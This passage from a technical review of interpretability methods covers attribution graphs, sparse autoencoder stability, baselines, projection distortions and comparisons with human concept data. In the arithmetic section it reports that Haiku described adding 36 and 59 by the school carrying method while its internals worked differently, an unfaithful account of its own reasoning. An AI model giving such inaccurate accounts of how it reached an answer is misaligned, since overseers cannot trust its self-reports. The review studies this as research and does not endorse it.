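where *M* covers single links, *M*² covers paths of two links, and so on, and *I* is the identity matrix. The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the answer. On one prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, while the default of 80% left 55.

Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt that ends "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. The model has to complete the acronym with "DAG", so only the word's first letter matters here, and the three features can form one group.

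The last step is to intervene on the original model, usually by setting a group of features to the opposite of its normal value. If the graph has a direct link from A to B and attention is still fixed, turning A down will weaken B more or less by construction. A more informative test is whether the features that B should affect, and the model's answer, also change.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free code for making such graphs from open models. Someone still has to train the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

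### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have identified Texas as a middle step, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The main groups in the graph were these:

```
Dallas  → Texas ─────────┐
                         ├→ say Austin → "Austin"
capital → say a capital ─┘
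```

Features in the "say" groups promote particular words in the output. The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

When the researchers turned down the "Dallas" feature, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, while "say a capital" hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they turned down "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

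They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the group of features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they turned the Texas group down and the California group up, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", changing the state should not have produced California's capital. The swap is therefore good evidence that the model combines two relations, which correct answers alone could not show. In some cases, though, they had to adjust the features strongly to make a swap work, especially when the replacement was not a US state.

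Later studies repeated the test on more prompts, using Gemma 2 2B. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 such questions, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. They found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the graphs. Switching these features off made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong.

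Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to swap every US state for every other. They redirected the model's answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. However, they tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair and counted only the best result. Turning up the features for the new capital may make the model name it without using the state. The 72.8% is therefore evidence that the features are labelled correctly, but it overstates how often changing the state features alone changes the answer. The same method redirected 78% of swaps between authors of books, 42% between company founders and 19% between the first names of painters.

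### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

For arithmetic, researchers can check what a feature does on every problem in a range instead of guessing from sample texts. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and traced its answer to 36 + 59.

They found three main routes to the answer. One works out the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The other two estimate the sum, one more precisely than the other, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the last digit and the estimate point to 95.

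Between the numbers and the sum are "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The model can't do without some such step. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is high enough, so its total for *x* + *y* has the form $g(x)+h(y)$. But

$$[g(1)+h(4)]+[g(2)+h(3)]=[g(1)+h(3)]+[g(2)+h(4)]$$

If a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single feature can identify sums of 5 directly from the two numbers.

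Interventions mostly confirmed that the routes are separate. Turning down the features for "ends in 6" weakened the last-digit route but left the rough size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That would fit 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, turning down "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91, so the exact wrong answers are hard to interpret.

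Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Yet the graph for its answer in that conversation had the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. A map based on Haiku's explanation would therefore be wrong about how it adds.

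Both procedures rely on memorised sums of single digits, but the school method adds one column at a time and passes a carry to the next, while Haiku estimates the size of the sum and finds its last digit in parallel. This comparison is with the textbook method, not with measurements of how people add in their heads. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to look for similar mismatches in models' written reasoning.

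The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active on texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the publication year. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Ameisen and colleagues first labelled this feature "sum ends in 5", because that was what followed in the sample texts. They found the mistake by checking every sum. Most concepts can't be checked this way, so labels elsewhere in these graphs are probably less reliable.

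### Causal maps of image models

Researchers mapped links between concepts in image models before Anthropic's work. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), Kowal and colleagues found the concepts that a network uses at each layer for a class of images. They drew lines from the concepts in one layer to those in the next, with darker lines for larger contributions. They took the name from the connectome, a full description of the connections in a brain. Their map covers a whole class, so it is more general than an attribution graph but doesn't explain how the network classified a particular picture.

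Newer studies use transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that takes images and text. It uses a separate transcoder for each layer, and human experts work out the final circuit.

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. It compares transcoders with SAEs at three depths, in both the image and text parts of the model. With the same number of active features, the transcoders were as accurate as the SAEs or slightly better, so links could be traced without losing accuracy. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that published comparisons of the two have produced conflicting results about which is better.

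### Whether the links hold in the original model

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly but compute it differently from the MLP. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and measured the effect on later features in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted.

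In another test, the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the replacement, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The match got much worse over several layers, so short links are more trustworthy than long chains. The swaps and other interventions in the case studies worked better than this result suggests, but those tests were easier to pass because the researchers changed whole groups of features, usually looked only at the direction of the effect, and typically chose the layers where the effect was largest.

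Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easier to read by shortening the paths, but the shorter paths can leave out steps the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven consecutive "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. In the longer graph, however, "Copenhagen" features also activated "Denmark" features, and the two groups then strengthened each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph is inaccurate because it omits this interaction.

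Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features that people can inspect. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features rather than error nodes, with more weight for influential nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence on the answer that runs all the way from the prompt through features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports scores for a new cross-layer design on 100 prompts:

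| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each layer | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Even with the better design, 38% of the influence on the answer does not come from the prompt through features, although each node looks about 90% explained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a worse result from other work on feature circuits, in which the parts that researchers had interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness. A score of 1 means that a circuit performs as well as the whole model. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

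### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate. The examples they published are successes, so the Dallas and 36 + 59 graphs don't show what a typical graph looks like.

Error nodes sometimes hide the whole explanation. When a user deliberately scrambled the text of a request for malicious software, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. Larger dictionaries and better designs reduce the errors, but increasing dictionary size has diminishing returns.

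Holding attention fixed also means the graph can't show why the model attended to a particular word. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The method misses some links between concepts for the same reason. When Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used largely the same features, with 20 of the 27 in the shared groups active in all three languages. But the "opposite" features seem to influence "large" by changing where attention goes, so the method can't trace that link.

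Ameisen and colleagues propose explaining attention through pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. The number of pairs grows very quickly, so they also suggest training sparse replacements for the attention layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for cross-layer transcoders, cites later work on tracing attention through interactions between features.

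The graphs also leave out features that are inactive because something suppressed them. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar names turn them off. To find such suppressed features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examined features active for at least one of the two names.

Because each graph covers one prompt, it is hard to tell how general a link is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. One remedy is to use the part of each path weight that stays the same on every prompt. With millions of features, though, many pairs have a large weight even though they are never active together. The researchers therefore multiply the fixed weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of co-activation:

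$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. This removes many meaningless links, but it also brings back some of the problems of association. Very small weights can become important links, and a feature that always suppresses another gets no link to it, because the two are never active together. Restricting the map to a narrow subject works better. For addition, most of the fixed links made sense.

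Grouping features by hand can take one to two hours per graph. Patel and colleagues have GPT-5 mini do it from written descriptions of the features, for about 5 cents per small graph. They tested the groups by asking a language model to pick, from ten features, the one that belonged to a given group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of about the usual size and 67% for human ones. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions. When the language model had to pick out texts instead, it scored 82% for both. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

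Because the graphs take little compute to produce, researchers can search through many for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues processed 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a model choose ten graphs, and found two worth presenting. In one, the model under study continued the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model later named the Flathead River.

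Descriptions alone can miss what a feature does in a particular graph, so *ADAG* (2026) groups neurons by their links to the rest of the graph. Birardi and Paulo run each feature on four or five related prompts and assign it to a group by fixed rules, so anyone can check why it is in that group. On the Dallas prompt, their program sorted 458 features into eight groups, while a person had chosen 21 features and sorted them into five. In tests of whether the groups could be used to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin", the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38.

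## Testing a map before relying on it

An intervention can confirm one link at a time, but a map may have thousands of links, and it can also have faults in its nodes or in how it is drawn. Five checks cover most of these faults. The first is to retrain the dictionary and see whether the same nodes appear, because testing the links has little point if the nodes disappear.

### Check 1: train the dictionary again

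An SAE starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. If SAEs find the features a model really has, the seed should hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the seed.

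Two dictionaries list their features in different orders, so the researchers first had to pair the features up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions **e**, which determine when a feature is active, and once on the decoder directions **d**, which the SAE adds up in the reconstruction. Feature *i* counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner *j* and

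$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}'_j)\ge 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_j)\ge 0.7$$

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, which is much closer than chance would produce. In this model's 768-dimensional space, two random directions nearly always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

By this rule, the dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

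Links recur less often than nodes, because a link can recur only if both of its nodes do. If 42% of the nodes recur and they are spread evenly over the map, at most about 18% of the links (0.42²) can appear in the second map. If 30% of the nodes recur, at most about 9% of the links can.

A feature that appears in only one dictionary can look sound. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. But the feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

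Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a reliable map either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one design only 2% of the features met the 0.7 rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Loose matches were easy to find and could be meaningless. One pair with middling similarity matched a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and formatting.

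The size of the dictionary matters as well as the seed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, mostly on GPT-2, and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some features improved it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others duplicated features already there, so adding them made reconstruction worse and they could only serve as replacements.

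Larger dictionaries divide broad features into narrow ones, and they also merge separate features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one of them for the blue square, which lowers the sparsity penalty. A map built from the larger dictionary then has no "blue" node to link to other nodes.

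Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of the first. It broke an "Einstein" feature down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that small SAEs are incomplete and that the features of large ones are not basic units, so the best size depends on the task. They are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists.

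Very small dictionaries produce similar features when retrained. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when a 15-feature dictionary was retrained with five random seeds, 93.3% of the features matched on average. A map with 15 nodes may be enough for some purposes.

### How a graph can be stable when its features are not

Grandien and colleagues seem to contradict these results, because they call the graphs of their concept hierarchies stable across three seeds. For the standard TopK SAE, the standard deviation was only about 2% of the average for the number of nodes and 3% for the number of links, but about 19% for the number of nodes at the third level or below.

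However, these figures only compare counts, and two graphs can have the same number of links without sharing any. Grandien and colleagues did not match features between seeds, so their figures show that the hierarchy's size and general shape recur, but not whether "birds" has the same children each time.

There is also a geometric reason why the overall structure might survive when individual features don't. Suppose part of what a model represents lies in a plane. Three directions in that plane, 120° apart, can be combined with positive strengths to reach every point in it. If another training run produces the same three directions rotated by 60°, they can also reach every point. But the closest pairs between the two runs have a cosine of 0.5, so no features count as shared under the 0.7 rule, even though the two dictionaries describe the plane equally well.

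Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of the activation space. The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared a plane. The SAEs found the 80 nearly every time, but each of the 20 in only about a quarter of the runs. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

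In GPT-2, removing unstable features also did less damage to the reconstruction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that broad groups of features may be more consistent than individual features.

A mapmaker should train at least five dictionaries with different seeds, plus one half the size and one twice the size. A node passes if it has a match in at least four of the five, and a link passes if the matched nodes are also linked in those dictionaries. The pass mark is a judgement, but the mapmaker should set it before anyone looks at the results. If single features fail but their group recurs, the mapmaker should treat the group as the node. Any broad conclusion, such as "the model separates law from medicine", should also hold in both the smaller and the larger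 dictionary.

Users who compare published SAEs need to check that they started from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind Gemma Scope, the collection used for the biology map, that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Agreement between two of these SAEs may be partly due to the shared seed.

### Check 2: compare the map with a baseline

A pattern can recur in every run because the method or the text produces it. To check for this, researchers run the same procedure on something that lacks the structure of interest and see how much of the map still appears.

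The easiest baseline is to shuffle the activations. In the earlier co-activation example, feature A was present in 40 of 1,000 sentences, feature B in 50, and both in 30. If each feature's activations are reassigned to sentences at random, the two will share about 40 × 50/1,000 = 2 sentences, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.02. The real value of 0.5 looks far too high to be due to chance.

If both features occur only in one chapter of 80 sentences, shuffling within that chapter gives an expected overlap of 40 × 50/80 = 25 sentences and a similarity of 0.38. Most of the apparent link therefore comes from the features sharing a chapter. About 2% of such shuffles would reach the observed overlap of 30 sentences. That is unusual for one pair, but the same rate would produce about 200 false links among 10,000 pairs. The shuffle should therefore preserve everything that could explain the links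 without the model, such as how often each feature occurs in each document.

Comparison with an untrained copy of the network is a stricter test of the nodes. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, so a reader could not have told from the names that the network had learned nothing. The third baseline is a map of the words in the text, like the control for the biology textbook.

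Scores on standard tests need baselines too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of these features scored 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The restricted SAEs were also about as good as ordinary ones for editing facts, such as changing the country that the model assigns to Paris without changing the language.

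This doesn't mean that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the restricted SAEs could still turn each direction by up to 37° and learned freely when to activate each feature. With the directions fixed, a different SAE design explained only 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for its ordinary version and 79% for its restricted one. But a description score of 0.88 is poor evidence that a map has the right nodes.

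Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in these activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. A good overall reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that a map includes rare concepts.

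An average similarity can mislead without a reference value. In Grandien and colleagues' image hierarchies, randomly chosen features of the TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.61 on CLIP and 0.03 on DINOv2. A similarity of 0.65 between the children of "birds" would therefore be only slightly above the random average on CLIP but far above it on DINOv2.

A conclusion passes only if the quantity behind it lies outside the range that repeated baselines produce. A mapmaker who tests thousands of links has to correct for the number of tests, for example by using shuffled baselines to estimate how many of the links are false. The report should give the baseline next to the result, since the difference between them is what the model adds.

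### Check 3: calculate in the full space

Most published maps of features or words are two-dimensional pictures of points that have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Researchers usually draw them with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep near neighbours together but distort distances and cluster sizes.

For each point *i*, t-SNE turns the distances to the other points into probabilities:

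$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

It then arranges the points on the page so that similar probabilities, calculated from the distances there, match these as closely as possible. The program chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as perplexity.

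That choice removes information about how spread out each cluster is. If a cluster lies far from everything else and all the distances within it double, $\sigma_i$ doubles too and the probabilities stay the same. A cluster of twenty near-identical features can therefore fill as much of the picture as a cluster of twenty loosely related ones. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because the probability of a neighbour in another cluster is close to zero whether that cluster is far away or very far away. UMAP rescales distances around each point in a similar way.

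Any other drawing program would also introduce some distortion. Many SAE features are almost at right angles to one another, so they are all about equally far apart. On a flat page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. With seven points, the longest distance must be at least twice the shortest, and with 1,000 points, at least roughly 30 times the shortest. The map will therefore show some pairs of concepts as much closer than others, even when they are about equally far apart in the model.

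In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), Tara Chari and Lior Pachter measured how much t-SNE and UMAP distort data in biology, where researchers use them to plot cells by the activity of their genes. In the plots, many of a cell's nearest neighbours had changed and the distances between cell types were badly distorted. Chari and Pachter then trained a network to arrange the same cells in the outline of an elephant. By several of their measures, the elephant was about as faithful to the original data as the usual plots. The same geometric problem applies to maps made from an AI model's activations.

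Redrawing the picture with other settings exposes some of these faults, such as a cluster that breaks apart. It won't expose the equalised sizes, because the method produces them every time. It is better to make every calculation on the original coordinates and use the picture only to look for ideas. If two subjects seem to form separate clusters, the mapmaker can compare the average similarity within and between them in the full space, and do the same for random groups of features. If two concepts seem close, the mapmaker can check whether each was among the other's ten nearest neighbours before the projection.

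A drawing passes when each conclusion drawn from it is supported by a measurement and would hold without the picture. The choice of measure still matters. In the test by Bhalla and colleagues, using angles in the full space did not sort days, colours and temperatures into families.

### Check 4: change the context

A map may pass all three checks and still hold for only one kind of text. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, presented at the 2025 ICLR conference, Core Francisco Park and colleagues showed how much context can rearrange a model's concepts.

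Researchers placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid, so that neighbouring words were unrelated in meaning. They then produced long lists of words by moving around the grid one adjacent square at a time. Llama 3.1 8B received only the list, and to continue it correctly, the model had to infer which words could follow which.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list grew, the words moved into the shape of the grid. To measure the change, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

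$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average activation for word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 if not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations, and it fell as the model saw more of the list. The reorganisation was sudden, and the model also got better at naming a valid next word.

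Established meanings persisted alongside the new ones. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order, the two strongest directions still showed the usual circle from Monday to Sunday, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. A two-dimensional plot of the first two directions would have hidden the context's effect.

It is less clear what we can infer from the grid about the model's reasoning. A layer that mixed each word's activations with those of the words just before it would also make neighbours on the grid more alike, even if the model didn't represent the grid as a whole. Either way, mapmakers face the same problem, because a map drawn from those activations would put "apple" next to "sand" if they happened to be neighbours on the grid.

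A map may link two concepts when it is built from one kind of text but not when it is built from another. To check for this, the mapmaker keeps the list of concepts fixed and rebuilds the map from different kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and conversations. Two samples of the same kind of text will also produce slightly different maps, and that difference serves as the baseline. If maps from different kinds of text differ no more than that, the map can be treated as general. Otherwise, it should include only the links found in every kind of text, or state which context it describes. Maps built from a model's answers need the same test, with changes to both the earlier messages in the conversation and the wording of the question.

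### Check 5: compare the answers with the inside

The last check is whether a map built from the model's answers agrees with one built from its activations. The two maps can describe different things even if both are stable and beat their baselines.

Kumar and colleagues give a reason to expect disagreement in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They dispute the common assumption that a network's internal representations improve along with its performance. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured when the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled when these pieces interfere with behaviour that should be independent of them.

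The researchers tested networks that each draw a single picture, because each neuron's contribution can also be shown as a picture. Some networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same images. In the bred network for a skull, changing a single connection could open and close the mouth. The trained network drew the same skull, but its neurons' pictures were a jumble, and changing its connections tended to distort the skull.

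The skull example shows that identical outputs can come from very different internals, but it is weak evidence about language models. Drawing one skull doesn't require a network to learn what mouths have in common, while a language model has to reuse what it learns across an enormous range of texts. Haiku used largely the same features for "opposite" and "small" in three languages, which is evidence against complete fracture. But its separate routes for adding two numbers fit the idea that a model may handle one rule in pieces.

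*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) accepts the hypothesis and restates it in causal terms. Two representations may produce the same outputs yet differ when someone intervenes. In that case, asking the model more questions of the same kind can't tell them apart. Kumar and colleagues add that studying one neuron or a small group distracts from problems in the whole. This is a good reason to test links chosen at random instead of the most attractive ones.

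The taxi model is an example of the opposite case, because its routes implied impossible streets even though its internal map of Manhattan was good. A disagreement between the two maps therefore doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

A model that can put only part of what it represents into words may not have a fault. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence for a division between what a model can and can't put into words in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compare it with the human mind, where most processing is inaccessible. For example, people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the computations that keep them upright. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the accessible part differs from the rest in that people can describe it, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning.

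Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens to find the corresponding part of a language model. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. *J-Space*, an explanation from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. It adds that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

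The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who work on the workspace theory of consciousness that inspired the study, wrote a commentary on it, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They write that the reportable representations lie in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is not a fully independent review, because they discussed the work with one of the Anthropic researchers while it was in progress, and the study changed partly in response to their questions.

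If this division holds more generally, an internal map from the middle layers should match the map from the model's answers better than one from the earliest or last layers, and a poor match in those outer layers would not show that the answers are wrong. A map from answers would also leave out whatever the model uses but can't report. A model may fill such a gap with a plausible description, such as Haiku's claim to have carried the 1, which did not match the graph of how it added.

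The mapmaker can pick 100 links at random from each map and check whether each one appears in the other map, then do the same with 100 random pairs of concepts for comparison. The maps agree if the links appear far more often than the random pairs. The mapmaker then needs to explain each remaining mismatch. Absorption may have kept a broad feature from activating, the model's answer may change with the wording of the question, or the concept may lie outside the layers studied. An intervention can then show whether the model uses the disputed link when it answers.

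The standard a map must meet depends on its use. A link used for monitoring or steering should appear in both the map built from the model's answers and the map built from its internals, and it should hold up under an intervention. The map built from answers is enough for surveying what a model will say about a subject, provided that its labels aren't presented as descriptions of the model's internals.

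## Measuring people's concepts and scoring the match

A model's map can pass all five checks and still look nothing like the way people organise the same concepts. To test for this, researchers map people's concepts and score how well the two maps agree. Both steps are difficult, because people differ in their concepts more than they realise, and two reasonable scoring methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of maps.

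### Free association in people

Psychologists ask people for free associations much as researchers ask models, but each person usually answers a given cue only once. In a map of people's associations, a weight of 0.43 on the link from "doctor" to "nurse" means that 43% of people answered "nurse". In a model's map, it means that one model gave that answer in 43% of sessions. *Brands, networks, communities* notes that word-association data always combine the answers of hundreds or thousands of people and never come from one individual.

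Norms can miss weaker associations when few people respond to each cue. *Comparing child word associations to adult associative norms* reports 100 replies per cue for the Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus and 41 to 50 for the Birkbeck norms, both older British collections. If 4% of people would answer "doctor" with "lawyer", there is a 13% chance that nobody in a group of 50 will, leaving the link out of the human map. With 100 people, the chance is under 2%. The University of South Florida norms, which *Modeling Abnormal Priming in Alzheimer's Patients with a Free Association Network* treats as a network, cover more than 5,000 cues and come from more than 6,000 people. For Small World of Words, from which Abramski and colleagues took their cues, researchers asked 100 people for three replies to each cue, giving about 300 replies per cue.

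Some large projects let the list of cues grow. The one described in *Emotions in “the world”* started with an initial set of cues and kept adding the most common replies as new cues, until it had 7,006 in English and 12,571 in Dutch. In total, 38,497 Americans and 63,729 Belgians took part. Adding replies keeps the network connected but favours common words.

People answer many cues in a row, and *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials* reports that earlier replies can affect later ones. The study used pairs of cues such as "parasol" and "acid". Many people answer "parasol" with "umbrella", which brings "rain" to mind, and "rain" is also a reply to "acid". A model that starts a new session for each cue is not affected in this way. Researchers who collect their own human norms should therefore shuffle the cues for each person.

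### Odd-one-out judgments

The largest source of human similarity judgments about objects is THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 objects. The objects form 1.06 billion triplets, too many to ask people about. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, 1.46 million judgments were enough to predict the remaining choices almost as well as human inconsistency allows.

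The predictions come from a statistical model called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding). It gives each object *i* a list of numbers $x_{id}$, one for each dimension *d* and none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is then

$$S_{ij}=\sum_d x_{id}\,x_{jd}$$

and the probability that people pick *k* as the odd one out, leaving *i* and *j* as the pair, is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

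Training adjusts the numbers to fit people's choices while keeping as many of the numbers as possible near zero. With 1.46 million judgments, this produced 49 dimensions that people could name, such as "colourful" and "animal-related". *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a later version with 66 dimensions, based on 4.7 million judgments. More data barely improved the predictions but kept adding dimensions. The number of dimensions depends partly on the method, as it does with SAE features, so it isn't a count of what people know.

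Smaller projects can use a rule from *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli* to decide how many judgments to collect. For *n* items and *d* dimensions, the number is λ*dn* ln *n*, where λ is 2 for a minimal data set, 4 for a moderate one and 8 for a generous one. For 100 concepts and 10 dimensions, a moderate set has about 18,400 judgments. By the same rule, the first THINGS data set was just above minimal and the later one was between moderate and generous.

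The third item in a triplet affects the answer. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people treated chrome and moonstone as similar when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. Averaging over many third items gives one overall similarity, which may not apply in any particular context. Instructions also matter. The usual task lets participants decide what "similar" means. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* ran three versions, in which participants judged items by appearance, by use, or by whether people would find them together. A model and a group of people should get the same instructions, or the score will partly measure the difference in wording.

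### Property lists

Someone who leaves "has lungs" out of a list of a whale's properties may still think whales have lungs. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, avoided this problem by collecting properties in two steps. They first had eight people list ten adjectives for each of ten animals, and another eight do the same for ten US politicians. They merged synonyms and dropped adjectives that came up only once, which left 105 adjectives for animals and 105 for politicians.

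They then asked 1,000 other people yes-or-no questions about every adjective, such as "Is a finch smart?". Each question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 86% of the time. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The same two steps would work for a model, and using the same adjectives for people and models would remove the need to decide which of their phrases mean the same thing.

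### Pathfinder networks and students' grades

Researchers in education often start with people's ratings of how related two concepts are. If people rate all the pairs, every concept is linked to every other, so the researchers need a way to remove the less important links. The Pathfinder method removes a link if an indirect route connects the same two concepts and every step on that route is shorter than the link. Suppose the distance from dog to wolf is 1, from dog to cat 2, and from cat to wolf 3. Both steps on the route from cat to wolf through dog are shorter than 3, so Pathfinder removes the direct link between cat and wolf.

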